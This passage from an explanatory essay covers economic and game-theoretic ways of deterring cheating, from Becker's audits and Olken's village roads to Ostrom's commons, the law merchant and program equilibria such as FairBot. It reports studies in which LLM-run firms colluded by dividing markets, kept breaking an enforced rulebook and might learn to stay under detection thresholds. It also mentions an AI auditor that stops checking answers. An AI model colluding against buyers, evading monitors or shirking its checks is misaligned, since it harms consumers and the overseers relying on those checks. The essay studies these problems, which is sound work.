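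The result transferred less well to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. The adaptive solver submitted wrong programs on 57% of its tasks, compared with 84% for the solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But the adaptive solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the other solver, and its overall score was lower than the untrained model's. The researchers trained each version only once, so luck could account for some of the differences.

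They suggest a safeguard for an auditor that stops checking answers, though they didn't test it. A judge would rule on every answer the auditor challenges and on a random sample of the rest, and an error found in that sample would count against both models. If the auditor never challenged anything, the sample would be the only deterrent. With Ω = 1, D = 4 and a judge who makes no mistakes, it would have to cover more than 25% of answers to satisfy Becker's condition.

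### Whether people follow the paradox

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another, and each theft gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. The other half were inspectors, who could spend 5 points to check one person and earned 10 for catching a thief. Everybody played 30 rounds with changing partners. The fine was 6 points for half of the rounds and 25 for the other half. Some participants faced the lower fine first, and others the higher one.

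Both inspection and theft fell under the heavier fine, and theft responded more strongly. In theory, inspection should have fallen from 83% to 20% and theft should have stayed at 50%. Inspectors checked more often than predicted when the fine was heavy, so people could expect to lose by stealing, and less often than predicted when it was light, so people stole more. The thieves responded fairly sensibly to the risk they faced, and the departure from theory came mainly from inspectors adjusting too little. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfectly rational. If so, a heavier fine may be less effective against agents who calculate better.

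In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared fines with bonuses. Standard theory predicts that fining people caught breaking a rule improves compliance, but that paying bonuses to people found keeping it reduces compliance, because the inspector has to pay the bonuses and so inspects less often. In the experiment, fines did deter rule-breaking. According to a briefing on the working paper, *Inducing Good Behaviour*, bonuses didn't make workers try harder, and the joint earnings of employers and workers were 19% higher with fines. The workers themselves earned less with fines than without them.

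In a more recent experiment, enforcers did the reverse of what the paradox predicts. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three, in which one player could take money meant for a charity. An enforcer chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, after seeing the size of the sanction. Enforcers chose a higher chance of detection for larger sanctions when a person had set the sanction, but its size made no difference when a computer had drawn it at random.

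This isn't a clean test of the inspection game, because the enforcers paid for detection and earned nothing from a catch. A self-interested enforcer would always have chosen a 25% chance of detection. The more important finding is that the potential thieves, who knew the sanction but not the chance of detection, expected the same chance on average whatever the sanction. At the highest sanction, someone who cares only about money should take the charity's share unless they think the chance of detection is above 44%. Their beliefs about audits can therefore determine whether they steal, so an auditor who checks often but tells nobody loses much of the benefit.

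### Audits of village roads

The best-known field experiment, Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a road with a public grant of around $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Before building started, 283 randomly chosen villages were told that an audit was certain.

To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig sample holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel had gone into them. He used surveys to find local prices and wages, and built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. He then counted the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the road should have cost as missing money.

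In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in audited villages. Olken puts the effect at about 8 percentage points, though estimates range from about 5 to 9 depending on the statistical method and whether they include smaller works such as culverts. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages that auditors visited only after construction improved as much as those they also visited during it. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that the savings more than justified the cost of the audits.

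Audits reduced theft considerably, but nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Becker's condition may explain why, since it depends on the chance of a penalty, and an audit doesn't always lead to one. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or breaches of the tendering rules. Such findings are embarrassing at a village meeting but won't get anybody convicted, and village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. Audits had the greatest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that about 6% of spending went missing in those villages.

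Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Olken notes that the officials may just have wanted reliable workers once they knew the road would be inspected, but it looks more like they switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors didn't examine.

He also tested an approach closer to the reputation view by sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost.

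The experiment supports Becker's condition but provides little evidence about the paradox. Olken fixed the audit rate, so the auditors couldn't do fewer audits when they found less corruption. A government that raised its fines and let its auditors decide how much to audit might get worse results.

### What an agent has to lose

All of these calculations assume that the agent can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell examined what happens when the agent cannot. Someone who can cause more harm than they can pay for takes too little care, because they have nothing more to lose once their assets are gone.

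Suppose the translator owns 2 units. A fine of 4 or 400 then costs her only 2, so the audit rate has to exceed 50% to deter her, however large the fine is. If she owns less than 1 unit, even checking every letter won't deter her, unless the bookkeeper can also recover what she gained by skimping. Becker's enormous but unlikely fine therefore deters only people rich enough to pay it. A similar limit applied to the Indonesian officials. The pay of the whole team running a project could be at most 3% of its cost, while around 24% of spending went missing on average, so losing that pay couldn't have been much of a threat.

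An agent can lose things other than money. A translator without savings still minds losing four weeks of good trade, and a village head minds losing an election. The penalties in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were training signals that made the penalised behaviour less likely, so they didn't depend on the solver owning anything. But such a penalty works only while somebody is still training the model.

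One reply to the judgment-proof problem is to make the agent's owner or employer pay. A translation agency has more money than any of its translators, and it can choose whom to hire and how to supervise them. The same goes for a company that deploys a program. But the agency then has to catch translators who skimp, and it may be no better at this than the bookkeeper was. It also has a reason to put the risky work into a subsidiary that owns nothing.

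The other reply is to require a deposit of, say, 4 units, which the translator hands over before she starts and forfeits if an audit catches her. It then no longer matters what else she owns. Fewer audits require a larger deposit, and at an audit rate of 10% it has to exceed 10 units. A translator who has only 2 units can't put down the deposit, however honest she is, although the bookkeeper could build it up by holding back part of her pay. She would also have to trust whoever holds the money, since a bookkeeper who keeps forfeited deposits gains by calling a good letter sloppy.

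## The view that agents need institutions with rules and judges

The translator would have less to fear if somebody other than the bookkeeper held her deposit. But that person would have to decide whether a translation was sloppy, and a literal, clumsy one may be fine for a customs form and useless for a sales pitch. If the translator and the bookkeeper never agreed on what counted as a proper job, an honest translator can lose her deposit, and a dishonest one can insist that she did what the bookkeeper asked.

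People who hold the institutional view think this gap also weakens reputation and auditing. A bad mark deters only if those who see it agree on what earns one. Zhu and colleagues' LLM agents cooperated much less when they had to guess which digit meant good, and Olken's auditors mostly reported paperwork faults that wouldn't get anybody convicted. So before anyone can punish a cheat, somebody has to define cheating, keep track of who has done it and settle arguments about particular cases.

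### A judge without police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) gives the best-known model of such an institution, with medieval merchants in mind. Traders in the model never meet the same partner twice, and news of what a trader did never reaches later partners, even indirectly. This rules out both retaliation and Kandori's contagion, so everybody cheats. If every trader knew what every other had done, the threshold for δ would be one half, as it is for two fixed partners. But keeping a large community that well informed would be far too expensive.

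So they add a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps a list of unpaid judgments. The judge has no police and can't seize anybody's goods. Each meeting between two traders then goes as follows:

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each either does the work or skimps.
3. A trader whose partner cheated may complain to the judge, at some expense, but only if he paid for the query in step 1.
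4. The judge finds out what happened and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge adds any refusal to the list.

Both traders do the work if they both made the query and neither is on the list. Otherwise both skimp, which amounts to refusing to trade.

The hard part is showing that a selfish trader would do all of this. Take the translator and the bookkeeper again, with δ = 0.8. Each expects four more weeks of trade, but now with strangers. Honest trade leaves each of them 1 unit better off than no trade. A query costs 0.25, a complaint costs 0.5 and the damages are 2. It is easiest to start from the last step.

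Suppose the translator has cheated and owes 2. If she pays, she can go on trading, which is worth 0.75 a week after the fee, or 3 over the four weeks she expects to continue. If she refuses, she keeps the 2 but loses the 3, so she pays even though nobody can force her to.

The bookkeeper will spend 0.5 on a complaint to collect 2 because he expects her to pay. If she refused, his complaint would warn everyone she met later, though he would never have spent 0.5 just to warn them. When they trade, skimping would gain her 1 extra unit but cost her 2 in damages, so she does the work.

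It is in a trader's interest to pay the query fee, even though in equilibrium nobody is ever on the list. A trader who skips the query can't complain if he is cheated, and his partner knows this and will skimp. He would save the 0.25 fee but lose a trade worth 1. Self-interest is also enough to make traders boycott people on the list, because a trader expects somebody on the list to skimp, and the best reply is to skimp as well.

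If paying damages costs the payer no more than the amount itself, the system holds when

damages ≥ gain from cheating,

damages ≥ cost of a complaint,

damages ≤ (1 − fee) × δ/(1 − δ).

Here damages can be anything from 1 to 3. The upper limit differs from Becker's theory, in which a larger fine always deters at least as well as a smaller one. If the judge awarded 5, the translator would rather give up trading than pay. The bookkeeper would foresee this and not bother to complain, so the judge would never hear of the offence and the translator could cheat as often as she liked.

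With these numbers, the system works for any δ above about 0.57, however many traders there are, whereas contagion needed about 0.93 in a market of 1,000. It is also fairly cheap, because when everybody follows it, nobody complains or pays damages and the only expense is the fee. In one much harsher example from Milgrom and colleagues, the system still works at δ = 0.9, even though a cheat makes seven times the profit of an honest trader, a complaint costs three times that honest profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer.

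All this assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and takes no bribes. It also assumes that finding out the truth takes no more effort than making the complaint, which is unlikely in a dispute about prose style.

The model was partly inspired by the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, raise much the same objection as they did to Greif's account of the Maghribi traders. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of public courts. By the 1260s the wardens they appointed to the fairs could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison merchants. Town and church courts competed for the same cases, and foreign merchants sometimes chose them.

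If that is right, the fairs aren't evidence that a judge with a list is enough. But exclusion still seems to have mattered where the courts had no power. In the 1280s, after a toll-keeper in Artois imprisoned a merchant travelling to the fairs, the wardens threatened to shut out everyone from Artois. Exclusion is also the law merchant's penalty, but here state officials threatened it.

### Commons that last

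The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied institutions that people had built for themselves. Her subject was the *common-pool resource*, such as a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation system, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared arrangements that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to meet eight conditions:

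- It is clear where the resource ends and who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more.
- Most of the people bound by the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have a cheap, local way of settling disputes.
- Governments respect the users' right to organise.
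- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

The coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey illustrates the condition about monitors. The fishers agreed on a list of fishing spots, drew lots for them at the start of the season, and moved one spot along each day. A boat in the wrong place was taking another fisher's turn, and that fisher was there to see it. Monitoring therefore took almost no extra effort, and the monitor had a selfish reason to do it.

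Many users keep the rules as long as they believe that others do. For them, a small first penalty shows that somebody is watching, and it doesn't ruin a neighbour who made a mistake or had a bad year. This approach conflicts with the idea of deterring people with a huge but unlikely fine.

Ostrom's case studies have the usual weaknesses. She looked at arrangements that others had found interesting enough to write up, and a community that gets on well may find it easier both to meet her conditions and to preserve its fishery. Experiments can separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of getting on well, at least on a small scale.

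### Talk, penalties and both together

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, simulated a commons in the laboratory. In the main version, eight players each had 25 tokens per round to divide between a safe investment and a shared one, whose return per token fell as the group put more in. The group gained most from the shared investment if it put in a total of 36 tokens. Self-interested players would put in a total of 64 and get 39% of that maximum gain.

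In some groups, players could talk but not enforce promises. In others, they could pay a fee to fine another player. The table shows the average share of the maximum gain that groups achieved.

| Arrangement | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
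| One discussion, fines adopted by the group | 93% | 90% |

In theory, non-binding talk doesn't change how self-interested agents act, so the second and third rows show that people aren't quite what the theory assumes. Players in the fourth row did worse than those with no institution at all, because they spent more on fining each other than they gained from it.

Groups that talked and then adopted fines did best, and hardly used them. But they chose the fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Groups that were offered fines but turned them down got 56%, perhaps because they had no fines, or perhaps because of the kind of group that refuses them.

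In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran a second experiment, mainly to study which institution people choose. They put 84 people into groups of twelve for 30 rounds. In each round, everybody first chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Each person then received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to a common project, which multiplied the gifts by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members of their community.

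In a community of twelve, each token given away returned only 0.13 to the giver, so a member who gave nothing ended up 17.3 tokens better off than if they had given all 20. In the community with sanctions, members could then spend a token to take 3 from another member or give them 1. Six tokens spent on punishing a member who gave nothing would take away 18, leaving that member worse off than if they had given all 20.

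According to Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, most people at first avoided the community with sanctions and chose the one without. The early members of the community with sanctions who gave generously also punished heavily, which was expensive for everybody. But those who gave too little soon gave more, the community became more profitable than the other, and people moved in.

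Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The table shows the last round of the original experiment and of four of the repeats.

| | Chose sanctions | Gift with / without sanctions | Profit with / without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
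| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |

The original groups had come very close to the highest possible average profit, which was 52. Five of the seven laboratories met every criterion that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance, and the results from the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, were in the same direction. Gürerk also found that a community with rewards alone did badly, because people mostly rewarded those who were already generous.

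Fines without discussion worked surprisingly well here, given how badly they worked in the commons experiment. One possible reason is that everyone here could see that the right behaviour was to give all 20 tokens. In the commons, the best total came to four and a half tokens per player, which few people would work out alone, so players could disagree about whether a given amount was greedy or fair.

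Neither experiment shows that sanctions would survive among purely self-interested agents. Such an agent would never spend a token on punishing someone, since most of the benefit goes to others. In the 2006 experiment, the order of names on the screen changed every round, so nobody could earn a reputation for being tough.

### Law as a shared classification

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, a co-author of the law merchant model, centred their theory in *What Is Law?* (2012) on agreement about what counts as wrong. They imagine a community without police, where people can punish a wrongdoer only by refusing to deal with them. They argue that law adds a single public classification of acts as wrongful or acceptable, with a recognised authority to apply it to new cases.

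Suppose the translator works for two clients and in any week has the chance to cheat one of them. At δ = 0.4, she can expect another two-thirds of a week's work from each client. Cheating gains her 1. She loses 0.67 if only the victim then boycotts her and 1.33 if both clients do, so only a joint boycott deters her.

Now suppose the translator hands in an unchecked machine translation. One client thinks this is cheating, while the other thinks it is efficient. Both know what she did, so neither a better record nor an honest witness would help. They need a common answer to whether it was wrong, given in advance by someone they both listen to.

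A client who joins a boycott of someone who cheated another client gives up useful trade. He will join only if he expects the other client to do the same for him one day, and if the common standard covers enough of the conduct he himself objects to. Hadfield and Weingast use these conditions to derive several qualities that lawyers usually demand of law on moral grounds. The rules have to be public, clear and stable so that clients can predict each other's reactions. The authority has to hear new arguments impartially, because a client whose concerns it always ignores will stop taking part.

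This explains well why punishment can be spread among many people while judgment is not. But the mechanism can enforce any classification. Translators, for example, could use the same kind of boycott against anyone who charged less than an agreed price.

### Rules for artificial agents

Most AI agents don't yet operate within institutions like these. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare them to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing. Ten carry on and come home with a catch, and there is no harbourmaster to fine them. Bariach and Law argue that making individual agents well behaved doesn't remove the advantage of those that aren't.

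Software can make a forbidden act impossible, which a medieval judge could not do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) explains in its review of earlier work that designers of rule-governed software call this *regimentation*. They distinguish it from *enforcement*, which allows the act and imposes a penalty afterwards. For example, a marketplace can reject any order that exceeds an agent's budget. This rule works without anyone having to catch the agent, regardless of how much the agent owns or how long it expects to stay.

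Regimentation works only if the system can recognise a violation as it happens. This is easy for a payment above a limit but harder for a bad translation, and some violations are patterns of steps that are each legal on their own. Somebody still has to review these cases afterwards and respond.

### Mediators and contracts

A *mediator* is a third party to whom agents can hand over their choice, with a policy that everybody knows beforehand. For the two traders, the policy could be: if both hand over their choice, do the work for both, and if only one does, skimp on that one's behalf. A trader who keeps control of his own choice does best to skimp, so the game becomes:

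| | Bookkeeper delegates | Bookkeeper skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Translator delegates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Translator skimps** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never leaves a trader worse off than skimping, and it leaves them better off if the other trader delegates too. Delegation works even if the traders meet only once, because the response to a cheat comes in the same round. But if neither delegates, neither gains by being the first, and mutual skimping remains an equilibrium.

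The mediator must be able to carry out the choice. That is awkward for a translator, who would have to let someone else control her working hours, but easy for a program that can hand over its access rights. Both traders also have to trust the mediator to follow its policy.

A *contract* leaves the choice with the agents and changes what they receive. Suppose the traders agree that anyone who skimps on a partner who did the work pays that partner 1.5 units:

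| | Bookkeeper does the work | Bookkeeper skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Translator does the work** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Translator skimps** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The translator is now half a unit better off working, whatever the bookkeeper does. Any payment above 1 makes working the better choice. In this game no money changes hands if both keep to the contract.

In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied this idea to programs that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a set of payments, and the others accept or refuse. The researchers proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. In their simulations, learning agents also did better with contracts than without.

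A large total can still be divided unfairly. If the bookkeeper makes the only offer, he can add a signing fee of 0.9. The translator then ends with 1.1, which is better than the 1 she gets without a contract, so she should accept.

A contract also needs someone to establish who skimped and to transfer the money. A program can transfer the money automatically, but it needs a reliable report of who skimped. Mediators and contracts solve the prisoner's dilemma in theory, but the theory assumes that much of the law merchant's work has already been done.

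### A market with a rulebook

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested an institution that prohibited a form of cooperation between LLM agents. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds. In each round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Economists call this a Cournot market.

One firm could make the first product more cheaply, and the other firm could make the second more cheaply. If each stops selling the product its rival makes more cheaply, both become monopolists and buyers pay higher prices. The experiment builds on work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who found LLM agents dividing a market in this way. With the demand and costs they reported, the price would be about 63 if the firms competed in the standard equilibrium and 70 if they divided the market perfectly. Dividing the market would also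 raise each firm's profit by about a quarter.

The firms couldn't talk to each other. They saw the past 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits, kept notes for themselves, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers compared three regimes:

- In the ungoverned regime, the firms had no rules about competition.
- In the "constitutional" regime, their prompts included a written ban on collusion, on dividing the market and on restricting output, with a warning that somebody might be monitoring them.
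- In the institutional regime, a public rulebook listed the possible violations and penalties, and software applied them.

The software had two parts. A detector, which was an ordinary program and not a language model, looked for signs such as high concentration, specialisation and firms changing their output in step. A controller then applied sanctions that rose from a warning to fines to suspension, and it could take only the steps in the rulebook. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm had to stop producing for a few rounds. Firms that behaved well could gradually return to good standing. Each round, both firms saw a notice with their own status and the other's.

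The penalties are based on Becker's condition, with the extra profit from colluding as the gain from cheating. This extra profit is about a fifth of what a firm earns in a perfectly divided market. A 35% fine would therefore have to be imposed in more than about 57% of rounds to make collusion unprofitable, and a 100% fine in more than about 20%.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times in every regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and each market's concentration exceeded the competitive equilibrium.

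| | Ungoverned | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The ban alone had no reliable effect. Two Grok firms colluded less with the ban, with an average grade of 2.40 instead of 3.20, while two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more, at 3.60 instead of 2.93. The instruction to maximise profit seems to have outweighed a ban that carried no penalty.

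The firms did not always follow the rulebook. The controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and only 9 of the 90 runs passed without any action. In the law merchant model, the threat of punishment alone is enough, but these agents either kept testing it or failed to work out what it implied. The fines also account for some of the fall in profits.

The result is large, but its cause is less clear. The notices included advice to diversify across products and a count of each firm's clean rounds, which was much more specific help than the written ban gave. A fourth regime with the same notices and no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered. The grades are also based on concentration and specialisation, two of the things the detector punished. A firm could have avoided fines by spreading its output more evenly without competing any harder, and the grades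 wouldn't show whether buyers paid less.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object to controlling algorithms with further algorithms because it leaves people with less and less to decide. They want auditing to remain under human control. Supporters of automated enforcement can reply that the rulebook and the log of every penalty were open to inspection. But people could inspect the log only afterwards, and enforcement was automated because the agents act so fast.

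A market of two firms also leaves out much of what makes institutions difficult. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they did not test markets with three or more firms, communication between firms, contracts, private information, or firms entering or leaving. They also expect that agents could learn to stay just under fixed thresholds. The rulebook didn't change during a run, so the agents could not rewrite it.

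Above all, there were no disputes. Every quantity was public, no victim had to decide whether to complain, and the software deducted fines automatically. If the translator says that a letter was good and the bookkeeper disagrees, a detector like this one has no public quantity to measure.

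## The view that agents can bind each other by modelling each other

Reputation and fines deter cheating through later consequences. Supporters of mutual modelling instead want each agent to make its own work depend on how the other will decide, which requires no record of past conduct and no prospect of meeting again. For example, if nobody can tell afterwards whether a translated letter was good, a bookkeeper dealing with the translator might do better to find out beforehand whether the translator will do a proper job.

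People can predict each other only roughly, but a program can take another program's code as its input. Suppose the translator and the bookkeeper each send a program to trade for them, just once. Each program receives the other's source code and then either does the work or skimps. As before, each side gets 2 if both work and 1 if both skimp. If only one works, that side gets 0 and the other gets 3. The study of games like this is called *open-source game theory*.

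### Cooperating only with copies

A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on this fact and proposes a program that does the work if the other program is identical to it, and skimps otherwise. Researchers now call this program CliqueBot.

If both traders send CliqueBot, each ends with 2. If the translator sends anything else, the bookkeeper's CliqueBot detects the difference and skimps, so the translator ends with 1 at best. Neither trader can gain by switching programs alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, an equilibrium in the choice of programs. The usual argument for skimping doesn't apply because it takes the other trader's action as fixed, whereas here changing the translator's program changes what the bookkeeper's program does.

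CliqueBot is also brittle. One extra blank line in the bookkeeper's copy makes the two files different, so both programs skimp. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write different files, so the traders have to agree on the exact text in advance. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues therefore looked for programs that respond to what a partner will do, regardless of how its code is written (*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, 2014).

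### Proofs about the other program

The main example, FairBot, does the work if it can prove that the other program will do the work for it, and otherwise skimps. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science students and faculty were asked this question, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would end without finding one and both programs would defect.

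Both programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs do the work". If S is provable, both programs will find a proof and do the work, which makes S true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs do the work.

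The theorem looks like a trick, but its proof is short. For the two FairBots it goes roughly like this:

1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, which states: "If Ψ is provable, both programs do the work." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then the system can prove what Ψ states, and it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together these prove that both programs do the work.
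3. If that is provable, both programs do the work, because of how FairBot is written.
4. So if Ψ is provable, both programs do the work. This is exactly what Ψ states, so steps 2 and 3 have proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ is provable, both programs do the work.

Neither program has to follow the other's reasoning about its own reasoning, so the regress never starts.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), for agents with unlimited time to search for proofs. FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although defecting would earn it a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The paper also describes PrudentBot, which makes a second check so that it can defect against such programs. So being predictable protects a cooperator only if its cooperation depends on its partner's.

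In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to real programs, which have limited time. Critch and his colleagues use it to study DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a FairBot that searches only for proofs of at most k characters. Two DUPOCs cooperate if k is large enough. A limit of 10 characters is too short even to prove that a program that always defects will defect, but a billion characters is plenty.

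Finding the proof can be slow, because searching through every possible string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs that tried the known proof first would finish almost immediately, but they left building a pair that runs on an ordinary computer as an open problem. They also show that certainty isn't essential. If each program proves that the other works with probability at least q, and then works with probability q itself, both work at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is at least 90% for q = 0.95.

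### The benefit of the doubt

A more lenient program might do the work unless it can prove that its partner will skimp. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It never takes advantage of a partner, because it skimps only when its partner will skimp too.

But if two CUPODs meet and k is large, both skimp. The argument is the same as for two DUPOCs, except that the statement that comes true if it is provable is "both skimp". So two DUPOCs, which skimp by default, get 2 each, while two CUPODs, which cooperate by default, get 1 each. With a very small k, the CUPODs would cooperate because neither could find a proof that the other skimps.

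Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen to organisations. Two firms that cooperate because each gives the other the benefit of the doubt might stop once they open their books to each other. The researchers suggest that each firm first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. The two could then inspect each other's rules and staff and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would have no legal force, but if the inspections were thorough enough, signing it would lead both firms to cooperate. However, a company's staff can ignore its policies in a way that a program can't ignore its code.

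*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, for one particular proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. Since no program can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which leaves CUPOD, the trusting program, with a payoff of 0.

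They also found a mistake in one of Critch and colleagues' easier examples, a program that skimps if it can prove "if I work, my partner will skimp". This program skimps even against a partner that always works. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program will skimp also proves the "if" statement, which makes the program skimp. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists.

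If specialists can get a three-line program wrong, the people who write trading agents will probably get theirs wrong too. Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, but two of the pairings among the eight simple programs they studied still depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

Their simulations are more encouraging. They started with random mixtures of the eight programs and let those that earned more become more common. Every population they tried became fully cooperative, although permanent defection was also an equilibrium. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. DUPOC was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium with the original eight programs. But the researchers chose the programs, and real programmers might write a very different mixture.

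### Simulating the partner

Instead of proving what its partner will do, a program could run the partner's code and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple solution. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its partner. Otherwise it runs its partner's program, with its own code as the input, and copies what the partner does.

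When two of these programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations, so a chain takes 1/ε runs on average. At ε = 0.1, the average is ten runs, and the chance of needing more than 50 is about 0.5%. The run that ends the chain does the work, and each run above it copies the one below, so both programs always do the work.

Now suppose that the bookkeeper sends Oesterheld's program and the translator sends one that works with probability p when it reads his code. Her program can't behave well only in the simulation, because it receives the same input there as in the real trade. His program works with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. She starts with 1 unit, loses 1 if she works and gains 2 if he does, so she can expect

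1 − p + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, her expected payoff rises with p, so her best reply is to work every time. At ε = 0.1, she gets an average of 2 by always working and 1.2 by always skimping. At ε = 0.6, always skimping gets her 2.2, which is better than working, because his program so often works without checking.

The same limit of one half applies to two traders who meet every week. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that this is because Oesterheld's program in effect plays a repeated game inside a single meeting. Each simulation stands in for an earlier round, and the continuation probability δ is 1 − ε. A smaller ε gives a trader a stronger reason to cooperate but makes the programs run longer.

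The method doesn't extend easily to groups. With three agents, each run that simulates the others starts two new runs, and on average 2(1 − ε) of these start simulations of their own. At ε = 0.1 this average is 1.8, and because it is above 1, the number of simulations can grow without end.

The traders don't have to agree on a method, which removes the worst weakness of CliqueBot. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his simulating program cooperates with a FairBot that searches for proofs, and that this pair is also an equilibrium.

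### Cooperating with similar agents

Nobody will prove mathematically how a large language model will act in a trade, but an agent may know that its partner runs on the same model, or on one that usually gives the same answers. If both are likely to make the same choice, that might be a reason to cooperate.

Suppose that with probability s the bookkeeper does whatever the translator does, and otherwise decides independently. If his independent choice is to skimp, the translator can expect a payoff of 2s from working and 1 from skimping, so she should work when s is above 1/2. The threshold is the same whatever his independent choice is. If a favour costs c and is worth b, the threshold is c/b, which is also the threshold for δ in a repeated game.

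This reasoning is controversial. Evidential decision theory lets her treat her own choice as evidence about his. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of her choice, and her working doesn't cause him to work. If he has already decided, a causal theorist would skimp even when paired with an exact copy of herself.

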